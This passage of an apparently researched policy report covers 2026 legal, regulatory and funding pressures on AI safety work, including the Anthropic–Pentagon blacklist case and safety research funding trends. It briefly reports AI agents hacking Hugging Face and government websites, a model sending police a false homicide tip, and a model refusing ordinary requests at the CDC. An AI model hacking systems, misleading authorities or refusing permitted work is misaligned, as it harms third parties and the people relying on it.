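The majority relied partly on two incidents that look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but nobody disputed that Amodei then told the department the company had no objection.

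The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the laws can't explain this disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but saw "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. The government had made the same argument to Lin, pointing out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years and got into trouble only when it refused the contract term.

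Lin had the better evidence on this point. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the same post that announced its punishment. He might have blacklisted a company that refused quietly, but refusal alone isn't the reason he and Michael gave at the time.

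Even on the D.C. Circuit's account, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for acting on a safety position. Amodei kept the limit on autonomous weapons because he doubted that the model could do the job safely, though the limit on surveillance had more to do with civil liberties. The Pentagon said it wanted to stop a supplier from having a say in military operations, and it did not dispute that AI can be dangerous.

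Some of the department's concern was reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An officer who doesn't know whether a model will refuse an order can't rely on it in combat. That was a reason to buy a different model, which the department was always free to do. It didn't justify Hegseth's announcement, which required even a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude for its accounts.

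The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic. Every developer shapes its model through training, so if that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the government could exclude almost any AI company it disliked. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank had cited Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI against it. A developer that sees its warnings used against it might reasonably decide to say less about the dangers.

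Several of the groups that supported Anthropic in court oppose AI safety laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from the Chamber of Progress, which opposed both of California's frontier safety bills, and from CCIA, which wants federal law to override state AI rules. The Cato Institute also joined a brief for the company. Someone who opposes safety laws because they give the state too much power over companies has the same reason to oppose the blacklist.

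On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant this one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

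### What Anthropic lost and what it feared losing

Anthropic's losses so far are much smaller than the ones it warned of.

| Area | What happened | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| Military work | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and eventually stopped using Claude | Anthropic would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients |
| Civilian agencies | At least a dozen had dropped or suspended Claude by early March | The ban would be permanent |
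| Business customers | One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its FDA work to a rival model | More than 100 customers asked what dealing with Anthropic might cost them |
| Total revenue | It rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third | It would be billions of dollars lower in 2026 |

The revenue figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the third-quarter rate, the $200 million military agreement was worth about one day of sales. The blacklist may still have hurt Anthropic, because revenue might have grown even faster without it. Lin blocked the broadest measures on March 26, only a month after they began, so nobody knows what a ban on dealing with every military contractor would have done. Anthropic warns of "material revenue losses" in its share prospectus, but companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus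 because investors may sue over anything left out.

Civilian agencies quickly returned to Anthropic. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that on October 27 Anthropic announced a 40 percent discount for government bodies. The company said weekly users of its government service had risen about eightfold since February. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* reports that the health department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, saying only Claude could meet its needs.

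After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was right, because the second designation was still in force. The Pentagon missed its own six-month deadline, but in October it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The Pentagon can't have thought that Anthropic was about to sabotage it, since it relied on Claude in wartime for eight months.

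The effect on other companies is harder to measure. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members had already lost contracts and feared similar treatment without a hearing. Thirty-eight people who work on AI warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the engineers who kept quiet. Employees of OpenAI and Google did speak up, filing a brief in support of their competitor.

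### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency confirmed it was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

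The FTC had ordinary grounds for an inquiry. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and some government websites, and one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The FTC may act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can reasonably ask whether the safeguards a company advertises work. Many safety advocates would ask for the same documents. The agency was also investigating OpenAI, whose president helps to fund the campaign against strict AI rules, so its scrutiny wasn't aimed only at a critic of the administration.

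The timing of the FTC's inquiry leaves room for suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also sits on Trump's AI task force, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The suspicion would be much stronger if the FTC dropped its questions to OpenAI and pursued Anthropic over similar incidents. So far the harm has been the work of answering the FTC's questions, though Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

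Even if the FTC acts in good faith, the inquiry could encourage developers to promise less. The law against deception punishes a company for breaking its promises, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by making fewer of them. The duty to publish a safety plan under California's SB 53 partly limits this.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The antitrust case is more directly about a safety position, although the government didn't bring it. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had called for a slowdown days before, and Altman and Musk had backed him.

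Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. If four car makers privately agreed to delay their new models by a year, they would be in serious legal trouble. But a plaintiff has to show an agreement, and chief executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The suit therefore looks weak against the executives' public statements. It would be much stronger against a private deal to stop training larger models.

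Some safety advocates want such a deal, so the legal risk is real even if this suit fails. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but a joint pause would need more because the companies would be agreeing to hold back a product. The suit has cost the companies legal fees, but they have not reported abandoning any safety project because of it.

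### OpenAI's demands to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business. In American civil cases, each side can subpoena people outside the case for relevant evidence. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute; Encode AI, which had filed a brief against the restructuring; and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

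OpenAI asked who funded the groups and whether they had dealt with Musk, but some of its demands were broader. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said his subpoena covered the group's conversations about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees.

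Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several organisations had joined the opposition after Musk sued, and that it was fair to ask who was paying them. He said subpoenas were routine in litigation and denied that the company was trying to stop SB 53.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, since a company may want to know whether a rival is financing its critics. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had received millions of dollars from him. But the explanation doesn't show why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill, which had no obvious bearing on whether the restructuring was legal. Whatever OpenAI intended, that demand intruded on campaigning for a safety law. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great".

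Calvin said that Encode objected to OpenAI's subpoena, handed over no messages about the bill and never heard back. Encode has kept campaigning, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. The recipients still had to spend time and legal effort on their replies. Johnston described the most concrete harm, saying that insurers would no longer cover the Midas Project against lawsuits over what it published. This is his own account, but losing that cover would be a serious problem for a group that mainly publishes criticism of companies that can afford to sue.

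## Effects on research funding, staffing and direction

Johnston could describe how OpenAI's subpoena affected the Midas Project, but nobody can say as precisely how opposition has affected safety research as a whole, because that depends on how much research there would have been without it. Donors might double their giving and still give less than they would have without the opposition. They might also cut their giving for unrelated reasons, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

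A trend alone therefore proves little, but comparisons can help show whether opposition slowed the research. If it did, funding should have weakened after January 2025, when the American government turned against safety rules. It should also have grown more slowly than funding for other causes that the same donors support and hardly anyone attacks. American public funding should have weakened more than private funding, and more than public funding in Britain, where the government was less hostile.

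### Where the money comes from

Private funding did not weaken. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

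Most other funders expanded too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each funder gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Manifund is a grantmaking platform and is itself one of the funders listed.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 13% |
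| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | 3% |
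| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which also covers other global catastrophes. On these numbers, Coefficient supplied 72 percent of the money in 2025 and should supply 54 percent in 2026.

The totals are rough and count some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which then passes it on. Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a bigger uncertainty, because by November 1 the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants. Without that money, the 2026 total falls to $1.6 billion and Coefficient's share rises to 62 percent.

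The field also depends on one couple more than the table shows. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2026 Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn put $34 million into the same Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

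This funding is tiny compared with the industry's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Coefficient's $351 million was less than 0.1 percent of that, and the $566 million from all funders was 0.14 percent. If the 2026 forecasts hold, that combined share will rise to about 0.26 percent.

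This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it isn't evidence that opponents deprived the field of funding. Data centres cost far more than researchers, and the safety figures leave out what companies spend on their own safety teams. The gap also existed long before safety research had powerful opponents.

### Would it have grown faster without opposition?

Biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) is a useful comparison because Coefficient funds it too and it has far fewer political opponents. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million to $351 million, so both slightly more than doubled. By September 2026, biosecurity grants for the year had passed $150 million, five times their 2024 level, and AI safety commitments were forecast to reach six times their 2024 level for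 the full year. The 2026 figures aren't quite comparable, because the biosecurity figure covers only part of the year.

No gap opened between the two causes, which suggests that hostility to AI safety did not put this funder off. However, the comparison would not show the effect of an attack that damaged both causes, such as the campaign against effective altruism.

Giving also exceeded the funders' own expectations. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated its main round at $14–28 million but recommended $63 million. A donor who was becoming hesitant would be more likely to fall short of a forecast than to double it.

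Coefficient says it has grown because it thinks AI may transform society sooner than it used to expect, and because it wants safety organisations to be ready for donations from people who have grown rich from AI. Rapid AI progress also gives investors a reason to fight regulation. Funding and opposition could therefore rise together without either causing the other, so it would be wrong to credit opponents with the increase in funding.

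The clearest fall in funding came earlier, between 2022 and 2024. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) found that effective altruist funding for existential risk and other long-term causes was 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022. Funding for global health fell by 9 percent and for animal welfare by 23 percent. Attacks on AI safety can't explain why animal welfare had the largest percentage drop, but a shock to donors across the movement, such as the loss of FTX, could.

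FTX's collapse helped the opposition by giving critics of effective altruism their most useful scandal. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger admitted that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage". Some donors may have stayed away because of that reputation, though the growth since 2024 suggests that enough others did not.

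A few funders shrank or closed, but the reasons they gave were mostly internal. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, grants to businesses and grants for work close to policy. The friction over policy-related grants might reflect political caution, but the managers didn't say so.

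Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with several charities in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains that the organisation running the fund closed in 2025 and that the remaining money would go to narrowly defined projects. The fund totalled a little over $10 million, so its decline matters less for research than for what it shows about how generous the companies are to outsiders.

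### Government research money

Political opposition could do the most damage to public funding, because officials can cut it without persuading a private donor. Even so, the American record is mixed. The institute now called CAISI lost its first director and faced layoffs in early 2025. Yet in autumn 2026 the AI Forge programme was inviting American universities to apply for awards of about $1.5 million. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the programme with the National Science Foundation, in cooperation with CAISI. It pays for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance, all standard subjects in AI safety.

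Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million with money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power it valued at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied against state AI laws, so a company can oppose safety rules and still support safety research.

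These figures can't show which government has supported research better, because the American figure is the size of a single award and the British fund mixes public and private money. American public research is still the most likely place for a real loss, given what happened to CAISI. A fair estimate would need data on several years of both governments' spending on the same subjects, including work that agencies classify as security work.

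Public institutes struggle for reasons besides hostility. Berger told Smith that government institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff. Pay is probably one reason, since the problem extends beyond Washington. Philanthropy may also draw staff away. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's institute. Berger hopes that people will eventually move from nonprofits to regulators.

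### Researchers and papers

In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy and other non-technical safety work, according to a tally that relied largely on organisations' staff pages. A similar tally in 2025 found about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Part of the increase came from including organisations that the first count had missed. If the figures are roughly right, non-technical work grew faster than technical work, and it includes policy, the part of the field that investors and officials attack most.

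Individual organisations are also expanding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the nonprofit's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant, and Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. But AI companies have grown faster than the safety field. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

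Publications have grown even faster than staff. An AI model sorted nearly 56,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. It classed 48 as safety papers in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 it found 999 at the first two conferences alone, or 8.3 percent of their papers, compared with 1 percent in 2022. Silva and Oduro's count, which also covered other conferences and used different categories, rose steeply too.

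Attacks on effective altruist donors can affect only part of AI safety research. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that researchers could retrieve in full, about 150 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of nine did. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search could miss a funder thanked in an appendix. Even so, most of the growth seems to have come from universities and companies that don't depend on effective altruist money.

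The count is less informative about the research that critics find most objectionable. Across all years, it includes 657 papers on interpretability but only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control. Much of the work on the last two topics appears outside conferences, so if opposition had discouraged people from studying how AI might escape human control, these totals would hardly reflect it.

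Companies have closed some safety teams, but the best-known closures had little to do with outside opponents. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In October OpenAI also closed the team that advised on its readiness for AGI.

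Both closures came before Trump returned to office, and commercial competition explains Leike's complaint better than any campaign against safety research. Leike then joined Anthropic to do similar work, so the loss was greater for OpenAI than for the field.

### The shortage of experienced people

Coefficient says a lack of staff time is the main limit on its impact. It doesn't list political hostility as a limit, though a funder may have reasons not to mention that publicly. It has responded to the staff shortage by approving grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to interest other mathematicians in AI safety.

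The shortage is mostly of people with experience. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, admits only 4–7 percent of its applicants. In July 2026 another initiative, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and funded 33. Opposition has evidently not frightened off newcomers. Coefficient needs people who can judge research or found organisations, and it competes for some of them with AI companies that pay millions of dollars a year for safety work. (By mid-October its careers page listed no openings, so it may have filled some of its vacancies.)

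Political attacks might still deter senior scientists, who have more to lose than students, but nobody has measured this. A survey could ask experienced researchers why they turned down safety jobs and compare how many cite politics with how many cite pay, location or doubts about the work. For now, high salaries at AI companies are the better-supported explanation, because Coefficient says it encounters them when it recruits.

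There is no sign that opposition has slowed privately funded research by much. AI safety kept pace with biosecurity and exceeded its funders' forecasts, which is evidence against a large slowdown. The field's rapid growth could still hide a modest effect, and the American government may well have done less than it would have without the opposition.

### What opposition changed in the work itself

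Opponents might have influenced what researchers study or how donors behave without reducing total funding. The evidence for such changes varies in strength, and even a change that certainly happened may have had another cause.

Moskovitz has come closest to admitting that criticism affected funding. Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) announced that the foundation would stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. These included research on the moral status of AI systems, known as "digital minds". Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was also no longer eligible for funding.

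In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz gave his "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of a burden he was willing to bear, but the strain left him with less energy for causes he believed in less strongly. He also objected when people reduced his decision to "PR risk", saying that he lacked time, had disagreed with too many past grants, and didn't want to pay for platforms for people he loathed.

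Political pressure is therefore documented to have weighed on Moskovitz, the field's largest donor. Opponents of AI safety may have caused the cuts, but this is not documented, because the retribution he feared was for election work. He also wrote that AI safety deserved more of his attention, so the cuts weren't a retreat from it.

Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025. It became willing to consider funding work on digital minds again, as well as a wider range of "right-of-center AI policy" work. The second change suggests that it had previously turned down some conservative policy groups. If so, the restriction may have left the field with fewer useful allies during Trump's first months back in office.

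Ministers themselves announced the move from "safety" to "security" at the British and American institutes. Political influence on private funders' vocabulary is plausible at most. Coefficient now writes about "AI safety and security", even when describing grants it first made in 2015. Schmidt Sciences has renamed its safety programme "Science of Trustworthy AI", and the OpenAI Foundation prefers "AI resilience". None of them has attributed its wording to hostile politicians, and more of the work is now about security after a year of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

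Little evidence supports the further claim that new names pushed researchers away from the problem of controlling AI. AI Forge funds research on control under an administration that mocks the danger, and Redwood is expanding its work on the subject.

There is also no good evidence that opponents have made experiments more rigorous. Summerfield and colleagues, who asked for better comparisons in studies of scheming, are safety researchers themselves. Someone could test the claim by taking a random sample of scheming studies from before and after "Lessons from a Chimp" and counting how many included a proper comparison.

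### Funders and their shares in AI companies

Critics have more plausibly affected how funders handle conflicts of interest. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged in a viral post that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for METR's reviews of Anthropic and for alarming journalism about AI. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegations without checking them. It also cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and Tuna had transferred up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic to a nonprofit. A 0.8 percent stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion.

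Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought "no personal benefit". This answers the charge that he was enriching himself, but the conflict remains because the foundation has more to give away when Anthropic prospers. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models for testing.

On October 22 Coefficient announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. According to Manifund, Coefficient wanted its funding of AI policy to be independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. The criticism may plausibly have prompted the policy, since this reason closely matches the critics' complaint and the announcement came only weeks after Bass's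 post, but nobody has shown that it did.

The policy appears to leave the largest conflict of interest in place. The title of Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) refers only to future shares, and Good Ventures' backers acquired their Anthropic stake years ago. The Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule and accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees.

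Giving away shares also doesn't end the field's dependence on AI companies' share prices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares crashed, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink while the case for checking them grew stronger.

A market crash caused by a dangerous accident would make safety research more urgent, but a grantmaker suggested to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, that one caused by stalled progress might make it less urgent. Either way, a crash could cut the field's budget faster than its critics have.

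## What opponents could still do

Opponents of AI safety rules will lose control of Congress in January 2027, but they can still block a federal safety law, though they will struggle to pass laws of their own. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican votes to get a safety law past a Senate filibuster. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A Republican bill would need about 45 Democratic votes in the House and 16 in the Senate.

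The table rates the likelihood and damage of other methods opponents could use. Likelihood is the chance that a method has some success against safety work by January 2029. Low means under 20 percent, medium means 20 to 60 percent, and high means above 60 percent. Damage is the harm that would follow if the method succeeded. These ratings are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree.

| Method | Mainly affects | Likelihood | Likely damage | Reversibility |
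|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders, purchasing and agency budgets | Policy, public research | High: Trump already uses them | Medium: private research would continue | Good for orders, poor for lost staff |
| Federal ceiling on state laws | Policy | Low: Democrats will control both chambers | High if states got nothing in return | Poor: repeal takes another law, unless the ceiling expires |
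| Lawsuits against state laws | Policy | Medium: easy to file, but no ruling yet | Medium: one ruling could weaken several similar laws | Fair: states can appeal or redraft |
| Antitrust claims | Cooperation between companies | Low: plaintiffs must show an agreement | Medium: a joint pause would become riskier | Good: guidance or an exemption would help |
| Tax inquiries into donors | Research and policy | Low: none known so far | High: grants could stop before any ruling | Fair: money can return faster than staff |
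| Spending in the 2028 elections | Policy | High: the money and organisations exist | Medium: most voters want more regulation | Good: voters can reverse it later |
| Companies' cuts to safety teams | Research | High: OpenAI has made them before | High: outsiders have less access to the models | Fair: companies can rehire, but lose time |
| Scientific criticism | Research, funding, recruitment | Medium: some critics have good arguments | Low: it may improve the work | Good: new evidence can answer it |

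### The president's powers

The midterms took no executive power away from Trump. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) lists what the administration keeps, including the order against state AI laws, the Justice Department task force that enforces it, and the rules for buying AI systems.

The administration has used these powers erratically. Trump's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, but that work had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing that same month to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. By June, David Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement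 and Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Because the policy depends on so few people, it could become either more or less hostile to safety work.

The government can hurt a single company through its purchasing decisions, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Democrats have already asked the Pentagon and its suppliers about AI contracts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), and from January they can compel answers by subpoena.

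Budgets matter more for public research. Congress could fund technical staff at CAISI or bar the Justice Department from spending money to sue states over AI laws, but Trump has to sign the spending bills. Current funding runs out on December 11, when Republicans will still control both chambers. The next president could cancel an executive order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but rebuilding a research team would take much longer.

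The same powers could improve safety work. If federal agencies bought only from developers that let outsiders test their models, companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate, and the change wouldn't require a new law.

### Lawsuits against state laws

The Justice Department and companies such as xAI can keep suing states. The suits against Colorado never produced a ruling, because the state replaced its law first. A ruling against California's SB 53 would do more damage, since New York has a similar law and a judge there might follow the same reasoning.

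States will probably have more officials willing to defend such laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and will hold 30 governorships. These suits would have little effect on research, although researchers would lose some of the information that state laws make companies publish.

### Case one: a federal ceiling on state rules

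If Congress passed Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, with its three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, states could still regulate how people use AI.

They would get a lot in return. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records and staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would get $300 million over three years, or about $100 million a year. That is ten times what Congress gave it for 2024, so this ceiling would probably help public safety research.

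Enforcement would be the weak point. The draft puts oversight in the Commerce Department, which answers to Trump until January 2029. If the department chose not to enforce the audits, the states could not impose their own. Keith reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia also objects to the length of the freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years ago the best-known model was GPT-4, and since then OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face.

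The draft's freeze and audits both expire after three years unless Congress renews them, which at least limits the damage. A permanent ceiling with no federal duties would be far worse. Repealing it would take 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign, and until then developers might face no binding safety rules.

Opponents' best chance of getting that version is in the last weeks of the current Congress, when leaders could attach it to a must-pass bill. They failed to do this in 2025, when Republicans also controlled both chambers. After January, Democratic leaders would have to agree to a vote, and most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trahan's revised bill takes this approach and adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

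A ceiling could also come from people who support safety rules. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants strong rules, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Such a compromise is more likely than a freeze alone, but neither looks likely soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, did not expect one.

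### Antitrust claims

Customers, state attorneys general and federal agencies can bring antitrust cases. The chatbot subscribers who sued four AI companies in September will have trouble showing that public statements amounted to an agreement. Antitrust law could still deter a private deal to pause training, because companies that lose to customers in court generally owe three times the customers' losses. A lawyer might therefore advise against a joint pause even if the risk of losing were small.

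The threat would barely affect research that each company does alone. The law also protects customers, since without it competitors could agree to withhold products and claim they were doing so for safety.

### Inquiries into nonprofits

The House has already shown how far a committee can go in investigating a network of nonprofits. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, has financed left-wing groups through companies and charitable accounts. The Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on such funding in February 2026. In July it subpoenaed three of the groups, The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, after they declined to provide financial records. In October the committee's chairman, Jason Smith, threatened to question 21 of their officials and staff under oath, according to Zhang in The Epoch Times.

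The committee's interest in Singham already involves AI. In September Smith and another Republican chairman asked the Treasury and the IRS, the federal tax agency, to investigate whether groups tied to Chinese interests had helped fund opposition to data centres. They wrote in their letter that $278 million had moved through Singham's network, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). BreakThrough News says it takes no outside editorial direction, and its lawyers argue that the subpoena violates the First Amendment.

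This precedent would be hard to extend to the main AI safety donors. The committee's case rests on hidden money and foreign influence, but Dustin Moskovitz is an American who funds AI safety mostly through a foundation that publishes its grants. Smith also loses his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take over the committees.

Trump still controls the IRS. In September 2025 he ordered it to ensure that no tax-exempt group was financing political violence. An internal memo covering March to July 2026 lists at least four criminal investigations and four groups referred for audit, according to Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Officials also discussed a faster way to revoke groups' tax exemptions once their leaders had been indicted. IRS lawyers doubted that the method was legally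 sound, and the agency has not adopted it.

Federal law also forbids senior officials from asking the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer, as two Democratic senators reminded the Treasury in a letter covered by Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'*. The IRS manual rules out criminal investigations based on political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*. These rules help a group that goes to court, but they may not reassure a donor who wants to avoid trouble altogether. Kaminsky (2025) reported in *Inside the Trump-Induced 'Chilling Effect' on Liberal Philanthropy* that nonprofits halted grants and hired lawyers while the White House was still planning its crackdown. One British billionaire stopped all his charity's American donations.

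No official inquiry into AI safety donors had become public by early December 2026. One could exist, since the IRS memo doesn't name its targets, but the known cases only come near the field:

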